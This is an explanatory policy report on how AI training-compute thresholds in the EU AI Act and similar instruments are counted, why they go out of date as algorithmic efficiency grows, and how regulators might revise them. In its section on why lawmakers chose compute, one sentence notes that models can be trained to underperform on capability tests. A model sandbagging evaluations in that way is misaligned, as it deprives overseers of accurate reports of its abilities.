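# Revising AI training-compute thresholds through expert advice and delegated powers

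## What a training-compute threshold is and why it needs revising

A training-compute threshold is a number in a law or draft treaty that singles out advanced AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. Developers whose models exceed it take on extra duties. The main example is in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, which sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. A general-purpose AI model (one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks) trained with more than that is legally presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. It then counts as a model with systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

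A training-compute threshold becomes outdated because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, while also using more compute to train their largest models. Lawmakers foresaw this and gave the power to change the threshold to bodies that can act faster than a parliament.

### Counting the operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which chip makers use to measure a processor's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled.

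The European Commission (2025) describes the two ways to calculate the total in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an NVIDIA A100, an AI processor that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at peak speed. Real training runs fall well short of that because chips spend time waiting for data and for earlier steps to finish. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, put utilisation for language models at 20% to 60%. At 40%, an A100 would perform about 7.5 × 10^19 operations a week, and a developer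 would need 10,000 of them for about 13 weeks to reach the AI Act's threshold.

The architecture method starts from the model instead. A language model learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it stores what it learns in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Running one token through the model costs about two operations per parameter. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change costs about four more. Hence the usual formula:

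training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The formula gives 6 × 10^21 operations for a model with one billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of text, far below any general threshold now in use. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those active parameters count. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%. The two methods typically agree to within a factor of two, even when an outsider has to guess some of the inputs.

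There is less agreement on which computation to count than on how to calculate it. Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, covers everything a provider does to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning (further, smaller rounds of training) and generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run, partly because developers and their customers fine-tune the same model repeatedly and each round would require a new count. They also note that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training. This second argument has weakened, since Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on later training. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly updates the released model's parameters, but not abandoned experiments.

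### Why lawmakers chose compute

Compute thresholds are attractive largely because developers can tell in advance whether a model will cross them. A developer planning a training run that costs millions of dollars calculates the compute beforehand, and Erben and colleagues think it would typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins that the model will cross the threshold. The model's abilities can't be tested until the model exists. Tests are also easier to game, because a developer can choose favorable ones or train the model to underperform on others, whereas cutting compute to stay below a threshold makes the model worse if the training methods stay the same.

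Outsiders can, in principle, check the figure. A regulator can ask a provider for both counts and compare them. Cloud companies that rent out the chips also have billing records showing roughly how much computing a customer used, without revealing the model's design. But Erben and colleagues concede that comparing a provider's own figures would not expose outright fraud, and that regulators would need other governments' help to get cloud records because around 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

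Training compute also rises with cost, so a compute threshold leaves out universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 FLOP training run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million. These estimates cover only the final run, exclude salaries, and assume a chip rental price of $1.80 an hour, which Heim and Koessler call rather optimistic.

The most important reason for using training compute, and the one critics dispute most, is its link to capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. A chart of 231 language models by the research group Epoch AI shows loss falling as training compute rises. But loss does not directly measure what a model can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions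 of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training passed about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then improved sharply. Fine-tuning and similar techniques further complicate the link, because they use very little compute but can add as much capability as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

### A first filter

Heim and Koessler treat training compute as a rough indicator of risk, not a direct measure of it. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is loose. How dangerous a model is also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. They therefore propose using the threshold as a first filter to pick out the few models that merit a closer look. Crossing it should trigger notification, testing and risk assessment, and perhaps a few precautions that the developer can drop if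 the tests come out well. The test results should then determine which safeguards are necessary. EU law already uses a similar filter for online platforms, requiring those with 45 million or more monthly users in the Union to assess their systemic risks.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider whose model crosses the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations may try to show that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. Both kinds of mistake can therefore be corrected, though each correction takes staff and time.

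In a 2024 critique that Heim and Koessler answer, AI researcher Sara Hooker doubted that compute tracks risk well and warned that thresholds might quickly become obsolete. Calling the threshold a filter is a fair reply to her doubt, since a filter can be crude, but it doesn't address her warning. A filter in the wrong place either lets through models that deserve scrutiny or sends too many models to the few people who scrutinise them. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Heim and Koessler's answer to obsolescence is that regulators will have to keep adjusting the threshold.

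The AI Act's compute threshold is one of several. The first was in US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on taking office. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 added a threshold lower than the AI Act's to determine which models count as general-purpose. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that this is roughly the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset. A separate threshold applies to firms that modify someone else's model, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* summarises it.

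| Instrument | Line, in operations | What crossing it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | 10^25 | Presumption of high-impact capabilities; notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, security | In force |
| Commission guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Treatment as a general-purpose model: documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | In force, as guidance |
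| Commission guidelines, modified models | One third of the original model's training compute | The modifying firm becomes a provider, with duties for its modification; full duties if the model has systemic risk | In force, as guidance |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reports to the government on training plans, security of the model and results of safety tests | Revoked |
| US Executive Order 14110, models trained mainly on biological sequence data | 10^23 | The same reports | Revoked |
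| California SB 1047, fine-tuned models | 3 × 10^25 spent on fine-tuning | The fine-tuned version counts as a new covered model | Vetoed |

According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the EU duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The EU and the US deliberately set different main thresholds. As of July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model at 10^26, because the White House meant that threshold to cover future models. The EU's threshold of 10^25 already covered one officially reported model, Inflection-2, and by estimate a few more, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

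### What makes the number go out of date

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. It rises as researchers improve training methods, model designs and data. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that it doubles roughly every nine months. As a result, models trained with less compute than the threshold become as capable as earlier models that exceeded it. The duties attached to the threshold don't apply to these newer models, even though they have a level of capability that worried lawmakers when they set it.

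The other force is the growth of training runs, about four- to fivefold a year, which pushes more models over the threshold, including ones far behind the best of their day. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would exceed 10^25 at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, but their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007, too wide a range for an office to plan around. By April 2026, tens of models were expected to exceed it in the coming months, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Models reach lower thresholds sooner. Epoch AI had already counted at least 201 models above the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, and another 126 that were possibly above it, as The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported.

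Suppose the largest training run in some year takes 10^25 operations, and a threshold is set at that level. With efficiency doubling every nine months, a developer three years later needs only a sixteenth as many operations, about 6 × 10^23, to build an equally capable model. With the largest runs growing fourfold a year, the largest run by then takes 6.4 × 10^26. The unchanged threshold is now sixteen times too high to cover the original capability and sixty-four times too low to single out the largest runs. Someone who wants to keep covering that capability would lower the threshold, while someone who wants to cover only the leading models would raise it.

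Better hardware is a separate matter from better algorithms, though Article 51(3) of the AI Act, in the text on ai-act-law.eu, lists "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" together as reasons to amend the thresholds. Heim and Koessler suspect that the mention of hardware reflects a misunderstanding. A faster or cheaper chip doesn't change the number of operations that a given capability requires. The NVIDIA H100, successor to the A100, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so the 10^25-operation run that took 10,000 A100s 13 weeks would take 10,000 H100s about four, but the resulting model would be no more capable. The compute that a dollar buys has doubled about every two years for machine-learning chips, and with each doubling more firms can afford a run that crosses the threshold. This adds to concerns about the burden on smaller developers and the regulator's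 workload, and it may justify a higher threshold, but raising the threshold would leave out models that are as risky as before.

### Why legislatures delegate the revision

A legislature would have difficulty keeping a compute threshold current by periodically passing a new number. The Joint Research Centre began its scientific support for the AI Act in 2020, and the act was adopted four years later. At fourfold growth a year, the largest training runs grow about 250-fold in that time. Amending a single figure should be faster than passing a whole act, but it also gives every interested party an opportunity to reopen the rest of the law.

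A delegated procedure is any arrangement that lets a body other than the legislature change the threshold or, for a treaty, any route short of the full amending process. The AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold by a delegated act, subject to objection by Parliament or Council. Executive Order 14110 gave the task to the Secretary of Commerce, who was to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence and to update the technical conditions "as needed on a regular basis". Figures set only in guidance can change even faster. The Commission's working paper of early 2025 proposed 10^22 as the line for general-purpose models, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), and the final guidelines that July set it ten times higher. However, that revised a draft figure that no firm had yet had to comply with.

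Expert advice is needed because the facts are hard to get and harder to interpret. Developers publish little about how they train their models. Measuring algorithmic efficiency at the scale of the largest models would mean repeating very expensive training runs, so the evidence is thin and experts have to judge how much weight to give it. Erben and colleagues lean towards a permanent body with its own technical staff, because they think a committee that met only occasionally would miss trends between meetings. They also warn that, under this arrangement, developers could time their disclosures to influence the threshold, and the rules could change while a firm is partway through a training run of two to six months. (Heim co-wrote this study too, so its agreement with Heim and Koessler on many other points is not independent support.)

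Experts cannot fully settle where the threshold should be, because some of the choices are matters of policy. Erben and colleagues accept that science alone cannot determine how many models an office can examine properly, or whether the aim is to watch the newest models or everything above some level of ability. The AI Act divides the work accordingly. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, while the Commission keeps the power to amend the threshold. This also leaves the Commission free to wait. In April 2026, Bertuzzi found that it had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments were urging one.

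## Measuring how fast a threshold loses its meaning

Suppose that a model of a certain capability takes T0 operations to train on the day a threshold takes effect, and that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor g every year. After t years, the same capability takes

T(t) = T0 / g^t

With g = 3, a developer can match the original model with a third of the compute after one year and a ninth after two. With g = 10, a hundredth is enough after two years. Many researchers instead quote a halving time, the number of months it takes for the required compute to fall by half. It equals 12 × ln 2 / ln g. The nine-month doubling of efficiency in the earlier example corresponds to a g of about 2.5. Most recent estimates of g are higher, though they vary widely.

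Since hardly anyone can afford to repeat the largest training runs with old and new methods, researchers mostly infer g from existing models. For each model, they need the training compute, the release date and a measure of capability, usually scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Developers often keep the training compute secret, and a benchmark stops distinguishing between models once most of them answer nearly every question correctly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by Anson Ho, concludes that g is probably several-fold a year but calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

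### Three estimates from existing models

The most widely cited estimate is about threefold a year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using how well each predicted text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older research collection. They started from a scaling law in which loss falls as parameters and training data increase, then let a model's "effective" parameters and data grow exponentially with its publication date. A newer model thus counts as larger than it is, and the growth rate that best fits the data gives g. They compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, or a g of about 2.7. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which puts g between 1.8 and 6.3.

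This estimate is best read as a description of past progress. Its data stop in 2023 and cover only pre-training. Developers also introduced better methods and larger runs at the same time, so the statistics can't cleanly separate their effects. Epoch AI reports that a later calculation with updated data widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly 2 to 6, but this is probably the original result repeated, since it comes from a 2024 study and matches the original interval.

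In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around the short life of benchmarks by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Their equation predicts a model's score from the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, so they can rank two models that never took the same test. They then write capability as

C = k × ln(training compute) + b

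where k is how much capability rises with more compute when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers need e^(Δb/k) times less compute for the same capability. With k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, g comes to about 6.

The weak point is k, which Ho and colleagues could estimate from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, because they needed models of different sizes built with the same recipe. Their estimates of g were 5 and 4 for the first two families and 20 for the third. They were suspicious of the third but had no strong reason to drop it, and their full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

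The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The paper uses a simpler method. For each of a dozen capability levels, it takes the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the level with less compute than any before them and fits a line through them. The compute figures are Epoch AI's, and capability is a model's average on ten benchmarks in an index by the firm Artificial Analysis. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. An average that gives more weight to the lines the author trusts shows a 57-fold fall, rounded to 60 in the title.

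The individual lines are very noisy, with declines ranging from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest line compares xAI's Grok 3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level about a week later with an estimated compute far below Grok 3's. A week is too short for better training methods to explain that difference. After a critic suggested that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were driving the result, MIRI reran the analysis without them. The average fell only to 44-fold a year, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The author's overall estimate, which also takes earlier studies into account, is 20-fold a year.

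| Estimate | Central g | Range | Halving time | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 (95%) | 8.4 months | 1/7 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1–50 | 4.6 months | 1/36 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10 | 2–50 (80%) | 3.6 months | 1/100 |
| MIRI, median line | 16 | | 3 months | 1/256 |
| MIRI, overall judgment | 20 | 2–200 (80%) | 2.8 months | 1/400 |
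| MIRI, weighted average | 57 | | 2 months | about 1/3,200 |

### Why the estimates differ

The 2024 study estimates how much more capability better methods would get from a given amount of compute, while MIRI measures how quickly later developers match a capability level that someone has already reached, which it calls catch-up. Catch-up can be faster because later developers know that the level is attainable and can train on the first model's output. The first developer may also have used far more compute than it needed. A law meant to keep covering a fixed capability needs the catch-up rate, because a later developer could match an older, dangerous model using less compute than the threshold.

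Estimates of progress also depend on the choice of benchmark. In computer vision, an earlier study had found a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* argues that such results depend on how hard the target is. If it is easy, early methods can reach it with slightly more compute, so better methods seem to contribute little. If it is hard, early methods might need an almost unlimited amount, so better methods seem to account for nearly all the progress. MIRI's index is closer to the second case because it includes tests of using software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do two years earlier. Developers also tune newer models to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

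Distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one, accounts for less of the gap than one might expect. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate, while MIRI kept them in because it expects developers to keep using existing models to train new ones. But MIRI notes that including distilled models changes the Rosetta Stone results only slightly.

Some gains also appear only at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 trend implies for roughly the decade to 2023. They changed one component at a time in small language models and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements gave less than a twofold gain. Those they tested gave less than a tenfold gain together, and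 the total was still below a hundredfold after adding estimates for the others.

They attribute most of the rest to two changes whose value grows with compute: the switch from LSTMs, an older design for language models, to transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year, and the two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. But the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects that the results have to be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute.

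If Gundlach and colleagues are right, g is not constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the usual model is wrong to multiply compute by the same efficiency factor at every scale, and it sketches an extreme alternative in which better methods help only developers with enough compute to use them. A threshold near the largest training runs might then lose its meaning quickly while one at 10^23 lasted longer, and the erosion formula would become less reliable as T(t) fell further below T0. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that unabated progress could eventually let someone train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer processor, and no compute threshold would help then. If efficiency gains depend on scale, that would happen later.

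The choice of reference model can also greatly change the estimate of g. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use the same efficient design, called mixture of experts. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. An estimate of g therefore means little without a stated reference model, which for a regulator should be a recent one.

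Better data may matter more than better algorithms, at least in small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han combined public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 in runs of up to 10^19 operations. Over the whole period, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Measured jointly, efficiency grew by a factor of only 1.57 a year. Patel and Han think their runs were too small to show many of the gains, and they did not test synthetic data. They also suspect that careful filtering helps large models less, because large models have capacity for lower-quality text.

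Other published figures near 3 provide less independent confirmation than they appear to. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists sources with halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months. The first is the 2024 study, the second is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the third comes from the falling price of running open models, corrected for cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the price-based rate at 3.22, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75, and cites its agreement with the training estimates as a reason to pool them. But the price of running a model is a different quantity from the compute needed to train it, so the match could be a coincidence.

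For a regulator choosing a single value today, 3 is probably too low because it leaves out post-training and everything since 2023, while 60 would rest on a few noisy lines. Ho's guess of 10 is a sensible starting point, though he says it might change from one day to the next.

### Capability that the training count misses

Even a perfect value of g would describe only training. Developers can also improve a model's answers by spending more computation when it responds, known as inference compute, for example by letting it reason at length or having it produce many answers and picking the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model trained below a threshold as powerful as models above it. A model at the level of GPT-4 might make little use of most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute, but the paper also shows a case in which performance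 kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase. Adding inference compute to the legal count would be awkward because it depends on how people use the model, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

How much this distorts g depends on what the extra computation costs. MIRI scored reasoning models at their highest effort and ignored the cost, arguing that most tasks are cheap in absolute terms. It cites a paper in which language models developed working cyber exploits for about $24 each. The critic of its method replied that cost matters for the hardest tasks that models can usefully do now. If so, part of the apparent fall in training compute is a shift of cost from the developer to the user. For a regulator worried about misuse, MIRI's view seems safer wherever an attacker could easily afford the computation.

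The usual compute count for a distilled model covers only its own training and leaves out the computation already used to train the larger model it learned from. Epoch AI describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model BERT with 3% of its training compute. Synthetic data, which is training material generated by another model, has a similar effect. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts the computation used to generate such data, but it does not clearly cover the original training of the model that generated it.

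Still, a developer can't distil a model until somebody has trained a more capable one. Distillation therefore mainly helps developers catch up faster, and a regulator that already supervises the more capable model has some warning of what models distilled from it will be able to do.

Reinforcement learning after pre-training rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, and developers have used it to produce reasoning models. The AI Act's recital covers this computation, so the gap here is mostly in the research. MIRI's compute figures generally cover pre-training only. It guesses that later training adds less than 10% for the vast majority of the models it covers, but names Grok 4 as an exception. Epoch AI reports a roughly tenfold efficiency gain from early reasoning models on some science and mathematics benchmarks, but says there is too little public data on post-training compute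 to estimate a trend. This gap is serious because reinforcement learning now plays a large part in training the leading models.

### Does compute still rank models well enough?

Gaps like these are relevant to a 2024 critique by Sara Hooker, of the AI company Cohere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling the link between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and she expected fixed thresholds to fail to reduce risk. The reply that compute serves only as a filter requires only that it rank models roughly. Heim and Koessler add that asking whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds is misguided, because the two can work together.

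Later evidence gives some support to each side. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that compute still drives most progress at the frontier. Frontier training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period studied, while methods shared across the industry made training only 7.5 times more efficient. A regulator can therefore still find most of the most capable models among the largest training runs. The results of Gundlach and colleagues support the same conclusion, because if new methods bring the greatest gains at large scale, the firms with the most compute benefit most from them.

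Below the frontier, ranking models by compute is much less reliable. The same study finds differences of up to 61-fold in the compute needed to reach a given capability, which it attributes to technology specific to each developer. It also finds large variation among a single developer's models. A filter can tolerate a few misplaced models, but a gap that wide could let the most efficient developers stay well below a threshold that less efficient rivals cross with equally capable models. According to the study, developers' private methods matter most for making smaller, cheaper models more capable, which are the models a compute threshold misses.

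The efficiency estimates also strengthen Hooker's warning about obsolescence, which the filter reply does not address. A fixed threshold compares each new model with models from the year lawmakers chose the number. At g = 10, two years of progress shift that comparison by a factor of 100, more than the widest gap between developers.

Regulators could respond by building efficiency into the measure. Heim and Koessler call for more research on effective compute, which multiplies training compute by the efficiency gained since some reference date. A threshold in effective compute would, by definition, account for better methods. However, a regulator would have to estimate the efficiency of every developer's methods, which firms guard closely, and would face the reference problem that Gundlach and colleagues describe. The uncertainty about g would remain, and would now affect the assessment of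 each model.

### What to monitor

The most useful figure for a regulator to track is the least compute anyone has used to reach a chosen capability. MIRI shows how this figure can test an estimate of g. In September 2025, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index. MIRI predicted that by 29 September 2026 someone would score 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 operations, a 20-fold reduction. Its 80% interval ran from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. The critic, using the same data, expected about 3 × 10^23. If the least compute used by then were instead about 1.3 × 10^24, g would be close to 3.

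This record is easy to distort because the lowest compute estimate always sets it. An early version of MIRI's analysis put g as high as 200, largely because of errors in the compute estimates for a couple of models. A regulator can ask providers for the real figures, which outside researchers usually can't do. It would also have to test old and new models on the same version of the benchmarks, with similar limits on inference compute, and note which models were distilled. Otherwise it couldn't distinguish better training from a change in the benchmark or in inference compute.

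A sudden change in the rate is harder to spot. Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in the pace of capability growth and found that their method usually detected it within two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the method still raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. On real data, they found that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, just short of the doubling they had set as the test. An alarm like this is worth investigating, but it is a poor reason by itself to change a legal threshold. The method also measures overall capability, which can grow faster because developers spend more on compute, even if g stays the same.

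Counting the models above the threshold is useful for planning staffing, but it is a poor measure of g. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10^26. These counts would rise even if training methods never improved, as long as developers kept spending more on training.

If a regulator adjusts its threshold using the wrong g, after t years the threshold is off by a factor of (true g / assumed g)^t. Assuming 3 when the true value is 10 leaves it about three times too high after one year and eleven times too high after two. Across the range of 3 to 60 that *The Closing Window* cites, the error could reach 20-fold in one year. Frequent revision limits the error by keeping t small.

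An overestimate of g is easier to detect than an underestimate. If the assumed g is too high, the threshold falls too far, and providers notify the regulator of models that tests show are weaker than the reference. The regulator can therefore see the error in the notifications it receives. If the assumed g is too low, models as capable as the reference stay below the threshold, and their developers don't have to report them. The regulator would discover this only by running its own tests on models below the threshold, starting with those from the most efficient developers.

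## Deciding what the threshold should follow and how it should move

A regulator must choose between a fixed-capability threshold and a frontier-relative one before it can judge whether an existing threshold is too high or too low. A fixed-capability threshold has to fall as algorithms improve so that it keeps covering every model with a given level of capability, while a frontier-relative threshold has to rise as the largest training runs grow so that it covers only the models nearest the frontier.

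The AI Act's threshold is 10^25 operations, and the European Parliament and the Council reached final agreement on the act in December 2023. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, a model as capable as one trained with 10^25 operations then needs 10^25 / 3^3 operations by December 2026, or about 3.7 × 10^23. At sixfold a year, it needs about 4.6 × 10^22. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A threshold that kept pace with that growth would stand at 10^25 × 5^3 operations by December 2026, or 1.25 × 10^27.

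| What the threshold follows | Change per year | December 2024 | December 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capability, efficiency growing 3× | ÷ 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Fixed capability, efficiency growing 6× | ÷ 6 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| Fixed capability, efficiency growing 10× | ÷ 10 | 10^24 | 10^23 | 10^22 |
| Fixed spending on chips | × 1.49 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
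| Largest training runs | × 5 | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^27 |

After three years, the frontier-relative threshold is 3,375 times the fixed-capability one at the slowest of these efficiency rates and 27,000 times at the sixfold rate, so no figure between them would serve both purposes.

At the sixfold rate, the fixed-capability number would also have fallen below 10^23 around July 2026; at the threefold rate, it would do so in early 2028. The Commission uses 10^23 to indicate whether a model is general-purpose. Only general-purpose models can be classed as having systemic risk, so the stricter category would then start at a lower number than the category that contains it. The Commission could lower the 10^23 figure too, since it appears only in guidance. But the act's heaviest duties would still apply to hundreds of models, because Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute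 thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 that were probably above 10^23 in May 2025.

### Costs, defences and staff

If the threshold is partly meant to spare small firms, cheaper computing is a reason to raise it. According to Epoch AI, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. A threshold that rose at this rate would reach only 3.3 × 10^25 by the end of 2026. Cost therefore matters little compared with whether the threshold should follow capability or the frontier.

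Better defences could matter more. The Joint Research Centre study by Erben and colleagues points out that a once-risky model may stop being risky because other AI models help defend against it or society has become more resilient. This would justify raising a fixed-capability threshold to the next level of capability that still worries people. But nobody has a good measure of resilience. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes polls from June and September 2026 that found no detectable increase in the share of US adults experiencing cyber incidents after the release of Claude Fable 5, a leading model. That is mildly reassuring about ordinary crime over one summer, but it could reflect the developer's safeguards as much as anyone's defences, and a poll of individuals would miss an attack on a power grid. Resilience also differs between threats, since banks can install software patches in days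 but stockpiling vaccines takes years.

The regulator's limited capacity is the most practical reason to raise the threshold, though perhaps the least principled. An office that can examine 15 models a year gains little from 200 notifications. However, providers do most of the work under the AI Act, so raising the threshold to save the office's time also releases providers from their duties. The office could instead keep the current threshold and closely examine a sample of the models. If staff numbers determine the threshold, a government can also weaken the law by cutting the office's budget.

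### The case for following the frontier

Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They see a threshold's main function as finding models that could represent significant advances in capability. These models tend to gain new abilities first, so a regulator who studies them learns what cheaper models will be able to do later.

Following the frontier is also easier to do accurately. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold for the annual growth of frontier training compute. Compounded over three years, the top of that range is about 3.4 times the bottom. A regulator trying to follow a fixed capability would have to adjust the threshold for efficiency growth, which researchers can barely estimate. Even with a range of threefold to tenfold a year, which is narrower than the published one, the top is 37 times the bottom after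 three years.

Lowering the threshold would also bring in old models. Inflection-2, announced in 2023 with a reported 10^25 operations, matters little to anyone assessing new dangers. With a threshold of 3.7 × 10^23, the regulator would have to deal with many models that are weaker than Inflection-2 because developers trained them before the efficient methods existed. Erben and colleagues suggest that a lower threshold might need a second condition based on the date of development, which they expect would complicate the law considerably.

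The AI Act's wording mostly supports this target. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The European Commission's questions and answers on general-purpose models describe the systemic-risk class as models among the most advanced "at that point in time", and add that the class may change as the state of the art advances and society adapts. But recital 111 of the Act also says thresholds should be "strong predictors" of systemic risk, and a model does not become less risky just because a better one exists.

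Another complication is that the act compares models by capability, while a frontier-relative compute threshold compares them by training compute. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp is estimated to have used less than half as many operations as Inflection-2, yet it is far more capable. If algorithms improve so much that models trained with relatively little compute match the best of their day, a threshold that follows the act's definition might have to fall even as the largest training runs keep growing.

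### Dangerous capabilities that are no longer new

The main objection to a frontier-relative threshold is that a dangerous capability remains dangerous after newer models surpass it. Suppose that a model released in 2026 can give real help to someone making a biological weapon. A model of the same ability released in 2028 can give the same help. By then, many more developers can afford to build one, including some with poor security, but the threshold has risen 25-fold, so the duties no longer apply to models of that ability.

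How soon they lapse depends on the margin between the threshold and the largest run. Say the threshold is always a tenth of the largest run. A developer just below it has a tenth of the leader's compute but can use the same year's methods. If training runs grow fivefold a year and efficiency grows by a factor g, the leading model's effective compute grows by 5g a year, and the developer can match the leading model of

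12 × ln 10 / ln(5g) months earlier.

With g = 3 this is about ten months, and with g = 10 about seven. So within a year of a capability first appearing, someone could reproduce it without crossing the threshold. The real delay is probably longer, because this calculation makes two doubtful assumptions: that smaller developers know the best methods, and that those methods work equally well at a smaller scale. Still, the estimate is close to one measured gap. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, performed as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier.

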